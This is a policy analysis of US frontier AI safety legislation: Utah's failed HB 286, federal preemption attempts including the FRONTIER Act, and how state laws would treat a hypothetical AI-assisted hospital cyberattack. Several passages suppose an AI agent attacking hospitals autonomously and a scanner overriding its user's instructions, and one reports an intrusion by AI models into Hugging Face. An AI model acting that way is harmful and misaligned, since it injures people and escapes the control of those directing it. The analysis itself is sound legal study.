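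Neither defense protects an outside tester. Suppose an independent researcher opens accounts under false names, against a company's terms of service, discovers that its AI system violates the Texas act, and reports this to the company. The Texas defense counts feedback from anyone who believes there has been a violation, so the company could use her report to defend itself against the attorney general. It could also close her accounts and sue her for breaking its terms, and the act would give her no defense.

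In Colorado, a company could have relied on feedback for the defense only if it had encouraged deployers or users to provide it. This gave companies a small reason to invite reports but did not require them to promise anything in return. A company that wanted the defense could also have hired its own red team and required the team to keep the results confidential.

Legislators could protect outside testers by limiting these defenses to companies that have published a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. HackerOne's framework could be a starting point. The promise would be voluntary, but a company that refused to make it could not punish a researcher for her work and then use her findings to escape a penalty.

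## Utah's HB 286 and federal attempts to override state law

Utah's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A Republican sponsored the bill in a Republican-controlled legislature, but the Trump administration opposed it, and it died in the Utah House in March 2026. Although the White House cannot veto a state bill, Congress can override state laws, and the federal proposals of 2026 vary widely in how far they would do so.

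### What HB 286 would have required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), by Representative Doug Fiefia, used the common thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill would have required large developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks, and to summarize their risk assessments before releasing a new model. It did not ban dangerous releases or require audits. It preserved existing legal claims, so people harmed by a model could still have sued for negligence.

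HB 286 would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. California has the same deadline, but Utah's list of incidents was longer and included any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

The bill would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan if their chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Fiefia's inspiration was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

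The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The money would have gone into a fund for enforcing the law.

### How the bill died

A House committee approved HB 286 on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 5 the full House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and gives no legal reason.

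The Utah House put HB 286 on hold a week before the White House memo and filed it among its failed bills on March 6, according to the list of actions in PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 286*. The bill never left the House. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) wrongly puts the memo a few days before the hold, and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) wrongly reports that the bill died in the Senate. The second error may come from confusion with HB 438, Fiefia's separate chatbot bill, which the Senate rejected 12 to 15 on March 5, according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438*.

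The memo therefore cannot explain why the House first stopped, unless White House officials had already objected in private. But it may well explain why nobody revived the bill in the remaining three weeks. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo created enough confusion "to doom it". House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns.

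Those concerns are still unclear. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had raised national security but did not explain how. The opposition was also awkward because President Trump's December 2025 executive order had appeared to spare state laws on child safety, as Mintz (2026) pointed out. Governor Spencer Cox said regulation should be left to the states and he would intervene if companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state".

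On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The pressure continued. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, and said he shared the White House's view. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had also spoken to lawmakers in other Republican states to push for changes.

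Fiefia does not seem to have lost much support among Republican voters by opposing the White House. On June 23 he beat sitting State Senator Dan McCay 69.5 to 30.5 percent in a primary, and he is now senator-elect. The result doesn't show that voters chose him because of HB 286. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, and Utah legislators are considering adding compulsory audits.

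### Which federal actions can override a state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, and courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both laws. A federal agency can preempt state law through a binding regulation, but only if Congress has authorized the agency to make it. The president cannot preempt state law merely by announcing a policy.

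| Federal action | Effect on a state AI law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Can override it | The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it |
| Executive order | Cannot override it without authority from Congress | Executive Order 14365 |
| Lawsuit | Overrides it only if a court finds a conflict with a federal statute or the Constitution | The Justice Department's suit over Colorado's act |
| Agency policy statement | Cannot override it, though the agency can urge courts to adopt its view | The Federal Trade Commission's proposal |
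| Condition on federal money | Leaves it in force, but makes it expensive to keep | Limits on broadband grants |
| Memo to legislators | None | The White House memo on HB 286 |

The most sweeping attempt came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

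The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules count as "onerous" also lose access to any money in a federal broadband program that isn't needed for building networks.

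On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The commission contends that a law like Colorado's AI act is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's claim is slightly too broad, since agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety that the state laws could conflict with.

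### Colorado's rewrite

A lawsuit can affect a state law even if no judge rules on it, as happened in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 act on AI discrimination. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

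The suits probably added to the pressure, but they were not its only source, since Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order. Colorado gave up its rules before a court tested the administration's argument, so the outcome does not establish that the administration has the power to strike down state AI laws. A state with more confidence in its law, or more money for lawyers, might have waited for a ruling.

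### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

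Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter opposing the freeze. They warned that companies would "weaponize" the provision in court. The fear was reasonable, because almost any rule about an AI model's safety can be described as a rule about its development. A state duty of care like the one in SB 1047 would have been easy to challenge on those grounds.

The narrower *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) followed in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would impose federal duties that go beyond those of any state. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks.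 If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its use.

In exchange, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside assessments of how developers handle those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 is safe because it was already in force, but a developer would answer that Section 9(b) also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the developer's reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The June draft's three-year limit is gone, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

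Section 9(c) lets states keep laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI, and rules for the state's own use of AI. Under these clauses, Utah could require a child protection plan but probably not a public safety plan.

The bar would also cover developers that the federal duties replacing state law do not. California now requires a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years to publish and follow a safety framework. Under the federal bill, that developer would fall below the $1 billion spending threshold and would no longer need one. The gap is wider for incident reports, because Section 9 covers incidents involving any "AI model", while the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A state could not require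 the maker of a smaller model to report the theft of its weights, and the bill would not require it either.

In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation. A developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, whereas under SB 53 a court might count only one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

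### Lawsuits and state liability bills under Section 9

The hospital patient could still sue the developer. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the savings clause for general laws would protect her claim. Her complaint that the model lacked safeguards also falls outside the three areas in Section 9(b). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read "requirements" in a medical device statute to include tort duties, and Section 9(b) uses a similar phrase. But the savings clause uses the same words, so that reading would protect ordinary tort law too.

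That clause would not protect state bills written specifically for AI developers, but most would survive anyway because they cover who pays for an injury rather than disclosure, audits or reports.

| State measure | Probable result under Section 9 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Barred |
| Illinois's audits and New York's registration rule | Barred |
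| Connecticut's whistleblower protections | Kept |
| California's ban on blaming the AI (AB 316) | Kept |
| Strict liability, as Rhode Island's bills proposed | Kept |
| Product liability, as Illinois's bills proposed | Mostly kept, though a duty to warn about catastrophic risks could fall |
| A duty of care, as in SB 1047 | Probably kept, but without the published protocol, audits and incident reports |
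| A liability shield, as in Illinois's SB 3444 | Kept, since it imposes no obligation |

Oddly, Congress would stop states from requiring a safety document but leave them free to hold developers liable for every accident. The sponsors may have intended this, since Trahan's office says the clause matches the functions that the federal act takes over. Developers could still argue in court that a state liability rule obstructs the federal scheme, and a ban on dangerous releases would be most vulnerable to that argument.

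The bill does contain one liability shield, for licensed verifiers. A verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless victims proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If an autonomous agent injured 60 hospital patients, the patients could sue the developer for carelessness but not the verifier that carelessly approved its safeguards. California's original SB 813 had protected the developer instead, which was worse for victims. Still, a verifier that can't be sued for careless work has less reason to be thorough, since the only remaining threat would be losing its license.

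Under Section 9, states could still exempt good-faith security research from their computer-crime laws, as Washington has, because such an exemption puts no duty on developers. But they probably could not force a developer to let independent researchers test its model for catastrophic risks, because the section's coverage of outside assessments expressly includes access to models. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers more hacking than the state laws do. It includes help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available, even when a person directs the model. The bill's definitions do not explain "cyber weapon" or mention the system owner's permission, so a cautious developer might treat a penetration tester's attack code as one.

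### The change to floor preemption

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would turn Section 9(b) into "floor preemption". Federal rules would override weaker state rules but leave in place those that protect the public more, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

A federal floor would let New York adopt minimum standards for safety frameworks, as its pending S 10456 proposes, if they were stricter than the federal ones. But deciding which law is stricter can be difficult. SB 53 requires no audits, but it covers companies that spend too little on AI to fall under the federal rules on frameworks. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might find SB 53 weaker, while one that compared them company by company would keep SB 53 for the smaller developers.

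*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

### Other federal proposals on liability

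Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have discussed a bill closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

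The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text when the report appeared in September. It is therefore unclear whether injured people could sue for a breach of the federal duty, or whether they would keep their claims under state law. If they could do neither, the hospital patient would be worse off than she is today.

A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The draft takes the same general approach as the stalled bills in Illinois and Rhode Island, but would apply in every state if enacted.

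### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that companies cannot easily follow different rules in every state, as OpenAI did in Illinois. The trade group's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so. Keith reported that Schruers said such conflicts cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to leave a state.

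The trade group estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that depends on companies adopting AI faster without state laws and becoming more productive as a result. Broadband Breakfast notes that these assumptions are the group's own.

The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the frontier laws. The frontier laws apply to few companies, and California and New York require identical frameworks. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on chatbots or hiring, which affect many more businesses and differ more from state to state.

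Fiefia replied that states have acted because Congress has not, and that their experiments give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states keep control over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, Congress would handle much of what his own bill covers. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

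### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. In the new Congress, Democrats will still be short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what they pass. At a panel on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some legislation but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

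States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. No federal statute yet overrides the state frontier AI laws, so California's law remains in force, and New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027.

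## One incident under each law, and why some bills passed

Frontier AI bills that look similar can treat the same disaster very differently. Suppose that in March 2028 a man uses a commercial frontier model to attack a hospital network. He directs the model step by step, and it writes code that disables equipment in several hospitals. The attack seriously injures 60 patients and does $700 million in damage to the hospitals' property.

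The model's developer has $2 billion in yearly revenue and spent $200 million on computing power to train the model. In its published safety framework, it promised to suspend accounts that showed signs of hacking, but its staff carelessly missed the alerts about this account. The patients have lost $2 million each, so their claims come to $120 million. The hospitals' claims bring the total to $820 million.

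In one variation on this incident, the attacker tells an AI agent to attack the hospitals and leaves it to work alone, and it injures 120 patients. In another, a person directs the model and the code injures 60 patients, as before, but the hospitals had hired her to test their network. The comparison assumes that each measure is in force in the hospitals' state, even if it never became law.

This table shows whether the harm meets each measure's definition of critical harm, critical risk or catastrophic risk. SB 3590, the product liability bill, has no such threshold and covers even harm to a single person.

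| Measure | Person directs the attack, 60 injured | Model acts alone, 120 injured | Authorized test goes wrong, 60 injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
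| Michigan's HB 4668 | No | Probably | No |
| Illinois's SB 3590 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The next table shows who could take action against the developer and the most the developer could owe, counting the missed alerts as a single violation. The amounts for SB 3444 come from ordinary claims under existing law, because that bill creates no penalty for carelessness. The maximums are the same for the authorized test and the attack that a person directs.

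| Measure | Who could act | Person directs the attack | Model acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Attorney general | $20 million, plus damages with no cap | $20 million, plus damages with no cap |
| SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million | $1 million, or $2 million if the developer also fails to report the incident |
| RAISE Act, final version | Attorney general | $1 million | $1 million, or $4 million if it also fails to report |
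| SB 3444 | Patients and hospitals, under existing law | $820 million | $700 million, or nothing |
| SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million | $1 million, or $4 million if it also fails to report |
| HB 4668 | Attorney general | $1 million | $1 million |
| SB 3590 | Patients, and probably the hospitals | $820 million | $940 million |

Only SB 3444 would take away the patients' ordinary negligence claims. Under the other measures, they could still sue, but would face the usual difficulties of proving carelessness and causation.

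### Why the enacted laws miss the first attack

None of the three enacted laws clearly covers the human-directed attack, even though it injures more than 50 people. In AGORA's text of SB 53, as in the other two laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and this attacker supervised every step.

By contrast, the Michigan Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (HB 4668, 2025) covers a cyberattack that a model merely assists. But this attack is too small to qualify, because the bill requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

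SB 1047 would have covered the attack because its damage threshold was lower and it included models that give precise instructions. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have raised the $500 million threshold with inflation from 2026, but prices would have had to rise 40 percent to exclude this attack. If the damage had been $400 million, coverage would have depended on whether 60 injured patients counted as "mass casualties", a term the bill did not define.

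The three enacted laws still allow a penalty of up to $1 million, because the developer broke a promise in its framework. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the harm meets the definition, or that anyone was hurt. But the maximum penalty is about 0.1 percent of the losses, and there would be no penalty if the developer had never promised to suspend accounts. The developer might also argue that a framework legally covers only catastrophic risks, so a promise about human hackers doesn't count as part of one. A court would probably be skeptical, since the developer chose to include the promise in its framework.

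In Michigan, the attorney general could seek a fine of the same size. The bill would let the court consider whether the violation *could* have led to harm above the threshold, so the fine would not necessarily be small just because only 60 people were injured.

### Why the shield helps most when more people are hurt

When the model acts alone, the attack meets the definitions in California, New York and Illinois's SB 315 even if it injures only 60 people. SB 3444 and HB 4668 also require the higher number of injuries. Because a person launched the attack, the state would also have to show under HB 4668 that the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely.

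The main change for the developer under the enacted laws is that it must report the incident. Failing to report it would be another violation, with a penalty of up to $3 million in New York and Illinois if a court treated it as a subsequent violation. HB 4668 would only require a developer to describe in its own protocol when and to whom it will report incidents.

The developer could argue that one of the exclusions takes the incident outside the definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three enacted laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Developers are likely to raise this argument because an AI agent nearly always uses other software, such as a network scanner. The argument would fail here if the agent chose the targets and wrote the attack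 code.

Under SB 3444, the developer could owe less if more patients were injured. It could owe the full $820 million if 60 were injured, but it would owe the patients nothing if 120 were, provided it met the shield's conditions and its staff had been careless but not reckless. Its broken promise would not change this, because it came after the model's release.

The hospitals might still be able to sue. The Illinois bill bars liability "for critical harms", which it defines as either 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The hospitals' $700 million loss meets neither test by itself. Read literally, the bill would let the hospitals recover their property losses but leave the injured patients with nothing. The developer would argue that the injuries made the whole attack a critical harm, which is why the table gives two amounts.

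New York's original bill would have treated this attack more severely than the final law does. It banned unreasonably risky releases, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, and set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation. The state would also have had to meet the bill's "probable consequence" test, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls a narrower liability standard than SB 53's. However, SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for the catastrophe at all.

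### When an authorized test goes wrong

The hospitals' permission probably keeps the tester's work outside SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks. But the bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and an accident that injures 60 patients and costs $700 million might qualify. Even then, the state would have had to prove a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, to hold the developer liable.

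Under the enacted laws, the accident is probably not a catastrophic risk, because a person directed the model and the hospitals agreed to the test. Even so, the developer could owe a penalty for letting the test continue, because it had promised to suspend accounts that showed signs of hacking. An honest tester's account shows the same signs as a criminal's, so if the developer checked her identity and left her account open, it broke its promise as written. A sensible attorney general would probably not sue, and any penalty has to reflect the severity of the violation. But a cautious developer might suspend her anyway. The developer could avoid the problem by writing an exception for verified testers into its framework.

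Permission matters less if the model gets out of control. Suppose the tester leaves an AI scanner running overnight, and it shuts down equipment she told it to leave alone. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 list a model evading its user's control as a separate kind of catastrophic event, which doesn't have to be a cyberattack. All three also require a developer to report a loss of control that causes bodily injury, even to one patient.

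Under SB 3590, the patients could sue, but their case would be harder than after a criminal attack. They would have to propose a safer design that was still useful to legitimate users, including the tester. A model that warned her before running code that could disable medical equipment might meet that standard. The hospitals would have a weaker claim than the patients because they had ordered the test.

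### Liability and the companies covered

MultiState tracks thousands of state AI bills but counts only a handful each session that, like these, deal with catastrophic harm. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) describes the states as regulators of first resort in areas where Congress has been slow. That slowness helps explain why state legislators propose AI laws, but not why Illinois passed one and Michigan didn't, since it was the same for both states.

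The cases only partly support each of three explanations for why some bills passed. The most obvious is that legislators avoid strong liability rules. Bills might also be easier to pass if they cover few companies or resemble a law in another state.

| Measure | Changes liability for harm | Covers only large or frontier developers | Similar to an earlier frontier AI law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
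| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | No | Enacted |
| RAISE Act, final version | No | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| Connecticut's SB 5, frontier provisions | No | Yes | Yes | Enacted |
| Utah's HB 286 | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| HB 4668 | No | Yes | No | Stalled |
| SB 3444 | Yes, reduces it | Yes | No | Stalled |
| Rhode Island's H 5224 | Yes | Yes | No | Stalled |
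| SB 3590 | Yes | No | No | Stalled |
| California's AB 316 | Slightly | No | No | Enacted |

No enacted measure in the table gives injured people a new claim against developers or protects developers from existing ones. Every bill that would have done either stalled. So did an Illinois House bill on victims' legal fees, which would have made many more disputes worth pursuing, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). Legislators seem reluctant to change who pays for AI injuries.

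Strong liability seems to make a bill harder to enact. The main counterexample is SB 1047, which passed both houses even though it let the state recover damages. A weak liability rule doesn't guarantee enactment, since HB 286 and HB 4668 had one and have not become law.

The number of companies a bill covers explains less about why it passed. A narrow bill has fewer opponents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold, which narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties. But AB 316 covers AI systems of any size and passed without opposition, while H 5224 covered only frontier models and never left committee.

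Politicians also disagree about whether narrow coverage is good. Newsom complained that SB 1047 applied only to the largest models, but CCIA, the computer industry's trade association, reported that he had vetoed it because it was "too broadly written". Both accounts can be true only if "broadly" refers to the duties the bill imposed rather than the number of companies it covered.

### Developers and governors

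Support from a major developer probably helps a bill pass but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315. But Illinois legislators did not pass SB 3444, even though OpenAI supported it for months, and Anthropic's preferred bill, SB 3261, didn't pass in its original form either. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls OpenAI's support for SB 3444 a notable change for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills.

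It is also hard to tell whether a company's support helps a bill pass, because sponsors may first change the bill to win that support. Capitol News Illinois reports that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could conduct audits, what the audits should cover and how developers could protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the bill did not let private citizens sue. A vote for the amended bill therefore doesn't show whether legislators cared about Anthropic's approval or preferred the new text.

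Bills can pass despite industry opposition. Shortly before SB 53 passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed TechNet and other trade groups as opposing it unless it was amended, though the list may have been out of date.

A governor's position matters most after a bill has passed. It explains the different outcomes of SB 1047 and SB 53 better than anything in the table. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 was an attempt to turn the recommendations of Newsom's own expert group into law. Governors are more likely to sign policies they have asked for. Hochul got the changes she wanted to the RAISE Act by making them a condition of her signature.

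Governors have less control over bills that never reach them. In Florida, the House speaker blocked an AI bill that Governor DeSantis supported. The bills in Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island also stalled before their governors had to decide on them.

### The White House, incidents and earlier laws

White House opposition probably contributed to the failure of Utah's HB 286, but it did not stop New York's RAISE Act. National Law Review noted that Hochul signed the act days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that California's SB 53 immediately became a top target in Washington, yet New York copied it.

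Partisanship may explain the difference. The four states that enacted frontier AI laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures, which had less reason to defer to a Republican president. But Democrats also controlled Rhode Island, where the liability bills stalled. In Michigan, HB 4668 had a Republican sponsor and had been before the House for more than five months when Trump signed his order, so the order can't explain the early delay. Conservative opposition did not depend on the White House either. *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach*, from the free-market Mackinac Center, criticized the bill soon after its introduction.

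Recent incidents do not explain well why some bills passed. Pritzker signed SB 315 three days before OpenAI's models began their intrusion into Hugging Face, and the other three frontier AI laws are older. California's legislature passed SB 813 after the intrusion, but in August it removed the proposed commission and weakened the bill. Utah's HB 286 failed even though a suicide had inspired its child-safety rules.

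That evidence isn't a fair test of whether incidents matter, because most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July. Legislators will have a better chance to respond in 2027. The intrusion gives them a concrete example that Wiener lacked when he argued for SB 1047.

Having an existing law to copy seems to affect a bill's content more than its chances of passing. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that differences among the California, New York and Michigan bills showed that debates over AI governance were unsettled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* later reported signs of agreement on publishing safety frameworks, despite federal opposition. The enacted laws closely fit that description, since New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions.

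Having another state's law to copy can make a bill easier to draft and help its supporters answer the complaint that the state is creating unfamiliar rules. It may also help a governor negotiate, because she can ask legislators to match the other state's law. But SB 53 passed without an earlier state law to copy, and New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act before California acted. HB 286 failed even though it had California's law to follow.

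### What so few cases cannot show

HB 286 and SB 315 have the same three features in the table, yet one failed and the other passed with almost no opposition. Party control, White House pressure and developers' support might all explain the difference, but comparing the two bills cannot separate these causes. Seven explanations that can each be true or false give 128 possible combinations, but the table has only eleven measures, and several share the same combination.

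The cases are also not independent, because Illinois copied California and some of the same companies and trade groups lobbied in several states. If Anthropic's support helped in both places, that is weaker evidence than if two unrelated companies had won support for unrelated bills.

Sponsors also change bills to get them passed. The finished laws contain no new private claims partly because legislators removed strong rules along the way. The laws' contents may have helped them pass, but they are also a result of the political process. Most bills fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missed deadline or a crowded calendar, so a stalled bill doesn't prove that legislators rejected its liability rule.

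A better study would compare successive versions of each bill, record when companies and officials changed their positions, and interview the legislators who decided which bills got a vote. A new law in Utah would be more informative than one in Massachusetts, which would be another Democratic state following California's model if it enacts the frontier AI sections in its economic development bill. If Fiefia reintroduces the Utah bill as planned and it passes while the White House still opposes it, that will be much stronger evidence that a Republican state can act without the administration's approval.
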